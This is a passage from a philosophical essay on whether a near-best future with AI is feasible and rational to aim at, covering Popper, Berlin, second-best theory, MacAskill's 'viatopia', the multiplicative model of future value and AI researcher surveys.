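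Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, adds that people can sensibly work on things that are infeasible given what they now know. Eradicating a disease that has no vaccine isn't yet feasible, but that may be a reason to fund research into one. He also warns that goals that are each feasible may not be feasible together. A good future with AI may need safe systems, a fair division of their benefits and peace between countries, but effort spent on one isn't available for the others.

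Southwood and Wiens argue in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"* that an actual success proves possibility but not feasibility, because it might have been a fluke. They are replying to optimists, who often cite the abolition of the slave trade as something people once thought was hopeless, but they don't claim that abolition was a fluke. If an AI company took no precautions and its system happened to turn out well, that would prove that a good outcome was possible, but it would be a terrible reason for the next company to skip them too.

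Pessimists about AI often appeal to motives, saying for example that companies will never slow down or that governments will never cooperate. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, separates three things that such claims can mean: that people are unable to do something, that they won't do it, or that they can't bring themselves to do it. On his account, a person who would tend to succeed at something if they tried and didn't give up is able to do it.

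Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to make himself stop. Bill would succeed if he tried and kept at it, so he is able to stop and is still required to. Estlund thinks the same would be true if everyone were like Bill. If a long line of people offered Bill's excuse, it would be as bad for the last of them as for the first. In the *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), he concludes that a standard of justice can be correct even if no society ever has a real chance of meeting it.

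David Wiens disagrees, arguing in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* that weak motivation can limit what justice demands, at least when people have made a good-faith effort to overcome it. This dispute is about what people are required to do. But anyone estimating the chance of a good future has to account fully for what people won't do, regardless of who is to blame.

Estlund accepts this for practical plans, and says a proposal that ignores how people will actually behave is worthless. He discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but who will never write it if he accepts. Many philosophers think he should therefore decline, even though accepting and writing would be best. Plans for AI can have the same structure. Building a powerful system and then testing it thoroughly might be better than not building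 it, but if the developers will skip the tests, it may be better not to build it.

### When possibility itself is in doubt

Beliefs about what is possible also affect whether people try. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Trying* that nobody can try to do something while believing it to be impossible. If he is right, convincing everyone that a good outcome from AI is impossible would stop anyone from trying to bring it about. But people can still try to do something when they are unsure whether it is possible, as when they try a door that may be locked.

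Someone who is unsure can handle the doubt in the same way as the earlier doubt about whether an ideal society is contradictory:

P(success) = P(possible) × P(success given possible)

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that a good outcome is possible, and a 2% chance of achieving it if it is. Ben thinks there is a 2% chance that it is possible, and a 50% chance of achieving it if it is. Both should put the overall probability of success at 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%, but they should react differently to new evidence. A proof that a good outcome is possible would raise Ann's probability only to 2%, but Ben's to 50%. Ben therefore has more reason to work on the theoretical question of whether a good outcome is possible, and Ann has more reason to work on the practical obstacles.

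One easy mistake with this formula is to count the same doubt twice. If Ann's 2% already included the chance that the outcome is impossible, she shouldn't halve it. Another is to change the goal partway through the calculation. Someone might reasonably give a 1% chance that total and permanent control of a superintelligence is possible, and a 90% chance that a very good future with one is possible. If they used the first figure to estimate the chance of achieving the second goal, their estimate would be 90 times too low.

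## Whether it is rational to aim at utopia

A possible goal can still be a bad one to aim at, because some ways of pursuing a goal defeat it. A silent reading room is logically possible, for example, but a librarian won't get one by shouting at people to be quiet. Several philosophers think that people who aim at utopia make the same kind of mistake.

### Popper's argument against blueprints

Karl Popper, best known as a philosopher of science, made the case in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address. In outline, his argument is:

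1. Utopians reason that an action is rational only as a means to some end, so rational politics must first settle the ultimate end. They therefore start with a blueprint of the ideal society and then work out how to build it.
2. Neither science nor pure reason can settle which ultimate end is right.
3. People with rival blueprints therefore can't always resolve their differences by argument, so whoever wants to build one must win the others over or crush them.
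4. Building takes a long time, and people's ideals change along the way. To avoid going in circles, the builders must stop people from changing their minds.
5. So the utopian method tends to produce violence and tyranny, however kind its aims.

Popper agrees that actions are rational only in relation to some end, but denies that the end has to be an ultimate one. A town council can build a hospital because people are ill, without first agreeing on what the ideal town would be like.

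In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper adds that the builders won't know what they are doing. Rebuilding a whole society causes so much disruption that they have to ignore many complaints, but if they ignore complaints, they can't tell whether the plan is working. Engineers can design a whole factory on paper only because earlier engineers built many smaller things and learned from their mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience of building societies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the further danger that planners whose institutions don't suit people will try to remould the people.

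Popper recommends "piecemeal engineering" instead. He thinks reformers should look for the most urgent evils, such as poverty and disease, and change one institution at a time. If a new health insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust the scheme. In his 1940 lecture *Ideal and reality in society*, he argues that even a successful revolution would leave many mistakes for people to correct piecemeal, so they might as well start that way.

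Popper also thinks that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals. The philosopher John Danaher doubts this in a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). People disagree about which evils are most urgent, and their views change. Bullying and sexual harassment, for instance, were once low on most lists of social problems. The second, third and fourth steps of the argument therefore count against piecemeal reform too. Popper can reply that a wrong choice does less harm if people can reverse it. That seems right, but it supports taking small steps, not the claim that people agree more easily about evils.

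Fighting evils can't be the only aim, either. *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short note by the philosopher R. N. Smart, imagines a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. If only minimising suffering mattered, the ruler should use it. Anyone who thinks this would be monstrous must think life contains something good enough to be worth preserving.

It can also be hard to tell whether a project under way is piecemeal or utopian engineering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper at first regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, although Soviet planning now looks like a clear example of what he warned against. He didn't yet know how badly it had gone, but reformers also have to judge their projects before they know the results.

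### Berlin on unlimited prizes

Berlin argued that perfect harmony is a contradiction. In The New York Review of Books, he warned that people who believe in it anyway could justify any sacrifice for a society that would be just, happy and harmonious forever. He thought that Lenin, Trotsky and Mao had reasoned this way, treating the dead as eggs broken for an omelette.

Suppose a leader who reasons by expected value believes that a purge killing 100,000 people would raise the chance of a permanent utopia from 10% to 11%. If the utopia is worth as much as saving *V* lives, the expected benefit of the purge is equivalent to saving 0.01 × *V* lives. That exceeds the 100,000 deaths whenever *V* is more than 10 million, and a utopia that lasted forever would surely be worth more than that. A smaller increase in probability would only require a larger *V*.

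Berlin's answer, which he takes from the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, is that the deaths are certain but the utopia is not. The eggs get broken, and people get into the habit of breaking them, but no omelette appears. The leader has no good evidence that the purge adds the extra 1% to the chance of utopia. A government that has learned to kill its opponents may be less likely to create a just society, in which case the purge lowers the chance of utopia, and the more valuable utopia would be, the stronger the case against the purge.

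But this reply depends on the facts, and a leader could always claim that this time the evidence was good. A firmer reply is that morality limits what people may do even for a very good end. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs, but should still try to save lives. Similarly, a utopian can rule out killing people for the cause and still work for it by persuasion, research or voting.

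Philosophers disagree about whether such limits are absolute. Berlin allows that desperate situations may require extreme measures, but he refuses to compromise on slavery or on torture for political ends. Popper holds in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that no end could justify every means, and that a concrete, achievable end may justify temporary measures that a distant ideal could not. A limit that can be broken for a large enough benefit won't restrain utopians, because they believe utopia would meet that condition.

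Berlin's warning also applies to goals short of perfection. A near-best future could be worth more than 10 million lives, and so could preventing human extinction. Someone who has never thought about utopia could justify the same purge as a way of saving the world.

### A direction instead of a blueprint

Popper argues against people who have a detailed plan for a whole society. Philosophical Disquisitions contrasts them with utopians who think in terms of expanding frontiers, and quotes Oscar Wilde's remark that when humanity lands on utopia it looks out, sees a better country and sets sail again. These utopians have less reason to suppress new ideals, because they expect their own to change.

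They also need less agreement. In *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, Berg (2019) argues that people can make progress over time if they stop insisting on a complete ideal and rely on agreements that leave the deeper theory unsettled. A socialist and a conservative Christian might both want every child to have enough to eat, though they would disagree about almost everything else in the ideal society.

But a direction is useful only if moving that way makes things better. The straight path to the highest peak in sight may lead a hiker down into a swamp. Economists have shown that reformers can likewise make things worse by moving towards an ideal.

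### When steps towards the ideal make things worse

Suppose one company makes all of a country's paint, and its factory pollutes a river without being taxed for it. In the ideal economy, paint makers would compete, and each would pay a tax equal to the damage it did.

Let *q* be the number of tonnes of paint produced. The price at which buyers will take all of it is 12 − *q*, so the more there is, the lower the price. Each tonne costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to the river. The total benefit to society is what the paint is worth to buyers, minus the costs of production and pollution:

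12*q* − *q*²/2 − 2*q* − 4*q* = 6*q* − *q*²/2

A monopoly without a tax makes the most profit by producing 5 tonnes. Competition without a tax would push the price down to 2, the cost of production, and raise output to 10 tonnes. The other two cases follow in the same way.

| Policy | Conditions of the ideal met | Tonnes produced | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 0 | 5 | 17.5 |
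| Competition, no tax | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Monopoly, tax of 4 | 1 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Competition, tax of 4 | 2 | 6 | 18 |

Meeting either condition alone makes things worse. The monopoly was restricting output to keep the price high, which also protected the river. If the government can't break up the monopoly, its best policy is to pay the polluter 2 for every tonne, which resembles the ideal even less than the country's original policy did. The company would then produce 6 tonnes, for a benefit of 18 (ignoring who ends up with the money).

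The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956, known as the theorem of the second best. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the mathematics. A society chooses amounts of *n* goods to make their value, *F*, as high as possible within a limit, *G*, on what it can produce. Let *F*ᵢ be the value of a little more of good *i*, and *G*ᵢ the amount of productive capacity it uses. At the best point, every good satisfies

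*F*ᵢ / *F*ₙ = *G*ᵢ / *G*ₙ

For example, if a little more bread uses twice as much capacity as a little more cloth, it must also be worth twice as much. Otherwise the society could gain by producing more of one and less of the other. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something makes it impossible to satisfy this equation for the first good, the best remaining choice will generally break it for the other goods as well, even though the society could still satisfy it for them.

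Wiens points out that the proof isn't specific to economics. The variables could be freedom, equality and security. If a society can't strike the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it shouldn't necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and security.

However, Schwarz notes in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem is about the ratios between goods, and that it fails when the contributions of the different goods are separable, which roughly means that each adds its value independently of the others. He thinks this may be true of the most basic goods. If it is, and more of each is always better, the best achievable society is the one closest to the ideal, provided that closeness is measured by how much total value is missing. Suppose the ideal is 10 units each of two goods whose values simply add up. A society with 9 and 4 is better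 than one with 6 and 6, since 13 is more than 12, even though the first falls 6 units short on one good and the second falls only 4 short on each.

In the paint example, competition and the tax are valuable for their effects, not as basic goods, and the effects of each depend on the other. Most of the conditions on a utopian's list are probably like this. Free speech, for instance, may do more good in a country with honest courts.

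Utopians should therefore judge each step by its effects, not by how much it makes society resemble the ideal, and look for reforms that work only in combination. In an earlier paper, *Assessing ideal theories*, Wiens argues that the theorem is not a general objection to aiming at an ideal, but that it requires people with ideals to study causes and compare the alternatives. That is hard to do outside an invented example. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticizes the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes", and indeed no government knows the damage per tonne as exactly as the table states it.

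The example also counts against Popper. A reformer who changes one institution at a time and reverses whatever makes things worse would try and reverse competition, then the tax, without discovering that the two work well together. Here the reformer would lose only half a unit and could still find the subsidy. But if the best society required ten changes at once, small experiments might never reveal it.

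### Intending, trying and hoping

A utopian may choose good steps and still expect to fail. Can it be rational to aim at something you don't think you will achieve?

According to the philosopher Paul Grice, you can intend to do something only if you have no doubt that you will do it. On this view, nobody who thinks utopia unlikely can intend to bring it about. Donald Davidson replied with the example of someone who presses hard while writing in order to make ten carbon copies. The writer may doubt that the tenth copy will be legible, but if it is, the writer has made a legible tenth copy intentionally.

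Michael Bratman's work suggests dividing the question by distinguishing intending from trying. He thinks intentions are parts of plans: once you intend to do something, you treat it as settled and arrange other things around it, so your intentions have to fit together with your beliefs. Trying is less demanding. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The player knows the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Aiming at both still makes sense, because it gives a better chance of hitting one. The player is trying to hit each target, but can't rationally intend to hit both.

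Hoping requires even less, because you can hope for something you want and think possible without doing anything about it.

Suppose Ann applies for a job that has a hundred applicants. She can hope and try to get it, but she shouldn't resign from her present job, because that would treat success as settled. Similarly, someone who gives a near-best future a 1% chance can work for it without contradiction, while planning for the 99% of cases in which it doesn't arrive. A government that stopped funding pensions because it expected superintelligence to make everyone rich soon would be treating a hoped-for outcome as settled.

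Ann can also intend the steps she controls, such as finishing the application by Friday. An AI researcher who doubts that the world will turn out well can likewise intend to finish a safety experiment. It can also be rational to try for two incompatible things, so people can rationally work towards several good societies even if only one of them can exist.

Some goals become harder to reach when people aim at them, however likely success would otherwise be. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls these "states that are essentially by-products". An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and someone who tries to act naturally looks stiff. Elster thinks politics has similar cases. Taking part in a political campaign may give people self-respect, but only if they care about winning, because a campaign that everyone joined for the self-respect would give them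 no reason to respect themselves.

Utopia may contain many such states, including spontaneity, friendship and a sense of purpose. Elster's point rules out direct methods of producing them, such as ordering people to be spontaneous, but leaves indirect ones, which arrange the conditions and let the state come about by itself. For example, an insomniac can take a pill or buy thicker curtains, and a city can build squares where people might make friends.

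### Viatopia

One indirect method is to aim for a society that could find its own way to a very good future. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this strategy with two others for the transition to superintelligence.

*Utopianism* means working out the ideal final society and aiming for it. MacAskill rejects it because every generation has been confident about its utopias and later generations have found many of them horrible. He expects the same to happen to ours.

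*Protopianism*, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, means solving the most urgent problems one by one, as Popper recommended. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but thinks it isn't enough, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to set priorities. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Protopianism might not settle this, or it might lead them to put short-term gains ahead of the long term.

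MacAskill's own proposal is *viatopia*, a halfway stage in which society is well placed to reach a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career they want but knows that a good education will keep their options open.

His provisional list of conditions has two parts. The first consists of things that would help a society whatever it was aiming for:

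- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough cooperation to prevent war and other destructive competition
- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low risk of catastrophe

The second consists of things that would help a society steer:

- keeping a wide variety of futures possible
- helping people reflect on their values, and making them want to
- organising public debate so that better arguments win over time
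- making decisions in ways that let people achieve what they value as fully as possible
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

This avoids much of Popper's argument, since people with different ultimate ends can want the same things along the way. But viatopia may itself be a kind of utopia, because a society with abundance, no war, hardly any risk of catastrophe and debates that the best arguments win would be better than most utopias in literature. MacAskill could answthat viatopia is a stage to pass through, while a utopia is meant to last. That is a real difference, but it doesn't make viatopia any easier to build.

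The steering conditions are also less neutral than they look. A devout community that believes it already knows how to live may see no value in keeping other futures open, and may regard endless reflection as a temptation. In a viatopia, its members would be expected to treat their deepest beliefs as provisional. If they refused and became numerous, the last condition would require institutions strong enough to resist them, which would again raise Popper's question about what to do with opponents. The conditions are easier to defend as a liberal ideal, which people can argue for openly, than as something everyone already wants.

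Two of the conditions also conflict, because arrangements that nobody can easily overturn close off some futures, including ones in which people come to think the arrangements were a mistake. Constitutions face the same problem, and many deal with it by making change slow but possible.

Finally, the theorem of the second best applies to waystations as well as destinations. A society that gained much more technological capability without getting any better at avoiding war would meet one more condition on the list but could be in much greater danger. Viatopia therefore needs an order for meeting the conditions as well as a list of them. It can still be more useful than protopianism where the two disagree. If a new AI system would cure several diseases now but leave one company in permanent control of the economy, a protopian might see mainly the cures, while someone aiming for viatopia has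 a clear reason to object.

### Critics of AI companies' utopias

MacAskill thinks the companies racing to build superintelligence lack a positive vision of what comes afterwards, but the philosopher Émile Torres thinks utopian visions are a large part of the problem. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, which promise a radically better future through technology. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and object that a small, unrepresentative group is choosing a future for everyone. They would prefer AI systems built for specific, well-defined tasks, because engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

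Torres has also argued that belief in a future of almost unlimited value can make harm to people alive today look negligible. This is Berlin's warning applied to a new group, and it holds even if no one has a blueprint. It applies to viatopia too, because a near-best future is as valuable as most utopias.

The historical part of the argument is weaker. An idea can have bad origins and still be right, and some of its supporters may have reached it another way. It's also unclear how much the utopian beliefs drive companies to race, since a company that cared only about its share price would still have reasons to. People who think the future could be extremely good also have more to lose from a catastrophe, which should make them more careful, unless they believe their own project is the only way to reach that future.

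A company that believes a wonderful future depends on its winning the race can excuse almost anything that helps it win, from skipping tests to misleading regulators. It could set fixed limits on what it will do to stay ahead, but those limits would have to hold even when its leaders were convinced that breaking them would bring utopia closer.

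## How likely a near-best future is

An unlikely outcome could have a 40% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance, so anyone deciding whether to work for a near-best future needs to know roughly how likely it is.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. This leaves open how rare such futures are, which depends on how much possible futures differ in value. Similarly, if a home cook's dinners are all about equally good, nearly all of them are near-best, but if most are mediocre and a few are superb, hardly any are.

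On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, a future has less than half the value of the best feasible one if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of it. They test this on what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most people would surely refuse to swap this for the coin toss. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view isn't intuitively obvious, but they conclude that even a future like this could easily fall far short of half. (They add that someone can think a gamble better in this sense and still think it wrong to take, because it risks other people's lives.)

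Their claim that near-best futures are rare assumes that humanity survives and that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill think one serious flaw could remove most of the value of an otherwise excellent future. For example, future people might treat conscious computer programs as property, or settle only one solar system when they could have filled billions. They might give everyone constant bliss when friendship and knowledge also matter, or cultivate friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. They might never notice the mistake.

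Their model of this makes the value of the future, *V*, the product of several factors:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If four factors are at 1 and a fifth is at 0.1, their average is 0.82, but their product is only 0.1. Similarly, a phone with a superb screen is no use if its battery lasts one minute.

With five factors, the mean value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as the value of the best feasible future in the example, although their definition uses the 99.99th percentile. A mostly-great future is then one with a value of at least 0.24.

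To find the share of futures that reach a value *t*, let *L* = −ln *t*. The share is

1 − *t* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2! + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!)

For five factors and *t* = 0.2387, *L* is about 1.433 and the sum in brackets is about 4.124, so the share is 1 − 0.2387 × 4.124, or about 1.6%. Only about 0.2% of futures are near-best. The same method works for other numbers of factors:

| Factors | Mean value | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Share with at least half of the 99.9th percentile's value |
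|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

Going from five factors to ten divides the mean value by 32 but the share of mostly-great futures by less than 4, because the best feasible future also gets worse. That share also depends on which percentile is used to define the best feasible future. With five factors, the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures have at least half that value.

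The decision to multiply matters more than any of this. If the value of the future were the average of the five factors instead of their product, about 69% of futures would be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying by pointing to lives that go well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. That comparison is convincing for some flaws, such as the enslavement of most conscious beings, but less so for others, such as disappointing music, which might remove only a little of a future's value. The truth is probably a mixture of multiplying and averaging, but nobody knows the proportions.

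The factors may also be correlated. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is more likely to get other moral questions right. In the extreme case, all five factors have the same value, *x*, so the future is worth *x*⁵. About 13% of futures are then mostly great, eight times as many as when the factors are independent.

The model also leaves out negative values. No factor can fall below 0, so no future in the model is worse than extinction, although a future full of torture surely would be. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tentatively gives bad things such as suffering four to ten times as much weight as good things. Suppose that one future in 100 has a value of −4 and the rest follow the five-factor model. The mean falls from 0.03 to about −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction, but the share of mostly-great futures hardly changes.

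Finally, a future with a value near zero, such as 0.03, could still be wonderful by ordinary standards and seem poor only next to what humanity might have had. Similarly, someone with 3% of a billion-dollar fortune has $30 million. People who would be content with such a future have no reason to despair that mostly-great futures are rare.

### Fussy and easygoing views

How rare mostly-great futures are also depends on what makes a future good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if it implies that such futures are very unlikely (less than 1%, say) unless people make a special effort to reach one. A view is *easygoing* if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible views are fussy, whether or not those views put a ceiling on value.

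Someone who cares only about total happiness might think that value has no upper limit, and that doubling the resources put to the same use doubles their value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

Filling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because the best use of a star may be far better than most other good uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer this partly from how much experiences differ. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If a civilisation used 60% of all resources at 70% of the best possible efficiency, it would achieve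 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the possible value, which is too little to count as mostly great. But the evidence about efficiency is weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect Russell was exaggerating, and we can infer little about what a whole star could support from human memories of intense moments.

A ceiling on value would not let people get close to the best outcome without using everything if the ceiling applied to the whole universe, which may be infinite and contain countless other civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then be a tiny part of the total. Over so small a range, any smooth curve relating value to resources is nearly straight, so twice the resources would still be worth about twice as much.

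The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. In that case, it matters whether people count good and bad things together or separately. For example, let *x* units of good be worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and *x* units of bad be worth −*x*/(*x* + 1).

| Method | 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 5 units of good, none of bad |
|---|---|---|
| Together: subtract the bad from the good, then apply the formula | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
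| Separately: apply the formula to each, then add the results | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star produces one unit of good. It is worth ½, which just counts as mostly great. Humanity then settles every star it can reach, and things go wonderfully everywhere except around one star, which produces one unit of bad. If we count the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad star takes away ½, so the future falls just short of mostly great. On this kind of view, a small amount of good is enough to make a future mostly great, but a small amount of bad is enough to prevent it.

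Moorhouse and MacAskill allow one exception. A view is probably easygoing if it has a low ceiling, applies it to the difference humanity makes, and counts good and bad together. On such a view, billions of good stars easily outweigh the bad one. But they find the view implausible. It implies that if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of happiness, the future would be worth no more than extinction, and adding a single happy star would make it mostly great. The view may also favour extinction if there is no limit to how bad things can get, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a superb one.

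This argument applies only to views that can assign a number to every future, so it doesn't affect someone who thinks that liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale. The view without a ceiling also implies that a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find this absurd, and critics can treat it as a reason to reject the view rather than to think less of common-sense utopia.

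People who are unsure which view is right might try to average the values that the views assign to a future. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone is equally confident in three views, which put common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia counts as mostly great.

However, this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the view without a ceiling less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions whose effects they already knew. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this can't be right, and the methods they find more plausible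 give that view more influence, so near-best futures become rare again. But they call comparisons between views "very thorny" and don't argue the point further. The probability of a near-best future therefore depends partly on an unsolved problem in ethics, which better forecasts about AI can't settle.

### Could people steer towards a narrow target?

Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but planes are common because engineers set out to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people could likewise reach a near-best future by aiming for one.

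One possibility is that most people with power will come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. (Readers who doubt that any view is objectively right can substitute the view they would hold after careful reflection.) Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes behind many moral disagreements. People may also become so rich that they run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on others. Those who care about the distant future may save more than those who don't, and so come to control more of the world's wealth.

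The essay gives reasons to doubt each of these. People may choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do. Great wealth hasn't made most billionaires very generous so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Patient savers could pursue the wrong goals.

People today agree that health and wealth are good, but both are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. People who want the same things now could then pursue very different goals.

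Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, people have little reason to end up with exactly the same values, however long they reflect.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people with different values. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

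Trade works here because the majority is satisfied with one galaxy. If both groups wanted every galaxy for different purposes, neither could gain much from a deal unless one use of the galaxies suited them both. The essay compares such groups to two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover gives in to a demand. If people carried out even a few such threats on a large scale, the future could lose most of its value on views where small amounts of bad greatly reduce how good it is. Trade could also fail if only a few people hold power, because it's less likely that any of them has the right values, or if a majority bans things that a minority rightly prizes.

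People might also reach a near-best future without anyone aiming for it. Humanity became much richer over the past few centuries mainly because people wanted money for themselves. But people who pursue their own happiness have little reason to create additional happy people or to treat digital servants well. Forethought therefore considers this route unlikely if only a narrow range of futures is near-best.

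Even if people come to have good intentions, an early decision might already have permanently closed off the best futures, or competition might shape the future in ways no one chose. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful than the narrow target alone would suggest, but they don't think a mostly-great future is likely.

Some invented numbers show how much deliberate effort could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will make a serious effort to reach a mostly-great future, that such efforts succeed half the time, and that the chance of a mostly-great future without one is 1.6%. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.016, or about 6.4%. More than three-quarters of that comes from futures in which people make the effort. If these numbers are anywhere near right, forecasters should focus more on whether anyone will make that effort than on exactly how small a share of possible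 futures is mostly great.

### Tomasik's doubts about human control

Tomasik (2017), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, is more pessimistic. He thinks utopia is improbable even if human values of some sort keep control of the far future, though he says he hasn't thought about the question in great depth.

His first reason is that people want incompatible things. Some think a utopia must leave people free to do evil, while others think any evil would disqualify it. Nature lovers might want to simulate wild animals, including predators that tear their prey apart, which would horrify anyone who cares about the suffering of simulated animals. Some people would call a society that fixed its values permanently a dystopia, but a society that let its values drift might lose the ideals that people care about now.

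Second, no large society has been a utopia, and promising inventions have repeatedly disappointed people. Democracy is plausibly better than the alternatives, but the United States still has hundreds of thousands of homeless people. The internet spread knowledge, but it also spread malware and created ideological echo chambers. Tomasik thinks the best argument against expecting utopia is this general pattern of everything turning out to have flaws.

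He doesn't expect abundance to change this. Middle-class people in rich countries still bully, envy and insult one another. Like Schwitzgebel, he expects growing populations to make resources scarce again. A government could restrict this growth, but some people wouldn't consider such a society a utopia.

Finally, he points out that human control may mean control by a few humans. An authoritarian government could use advanced AI to dominate everyone else. Even if all of humanity negotiated a compromise, he expects that whoever held the most power when advanced AI arrived would largely dictate the terms.

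The point about power is serious, and it lowers the odds of the trades that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for. The historical argument is weaker. It gives good reason to expect flaws, but a society can have flaws and still be excellent. Anaesthetics have side effects, but they ended most of the agony of surgery. Tomasik accepts that it's partly a matter of definition whether a compromise that gives almost nobody everything they want would count as a utopia. A near-best future doesn't have to be flawless, so his historical argument counts against it only if the flaws are large.

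### What the published figures measure

According to Forethought, MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after analysing them further.

This 7% is an average value, not the probability of a near-best future. It could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a 93% chance of something worthless. It could also mean that humanity is certain to get a future worth 7% of the best, in which case the chance of a near-best future is zero. In the five-factor model, the average future has about 6.5% of the value of the best feasible one, but the chance of a mostly-great future is only 1.6%.

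In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,704 AI researchers from an October 2023 survey. The survey asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability for "extremely good" was 10%, the same as in 2022 but down from 20% in 2016. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%.

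The survey gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome. A common-sense utopia would easily qualify, but on a view that puts no upper limit on value, it is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. The question also covered only the effect on humanity, so respondents could ignore animals and digital minds.

Medians are also easy to misread. Each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, but the medians for the five outcomes add up to only 75%, so together they don't describe any one respondent's view. The median for "extremely good" was 10%, but the mean was 23%, because some researchers were far more optimistic than the median respondent. Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013. Their survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), gives 24% for "extremely good" across all respondents, with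 groups ranging from 17% to 31%. That figure seems to be a mean, and it is almost the same as the later mean. Comparing it with the later median would wrongly suggest that optimism had fallen sharply.

These answers are also getting old. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researchers' survey had another round in 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

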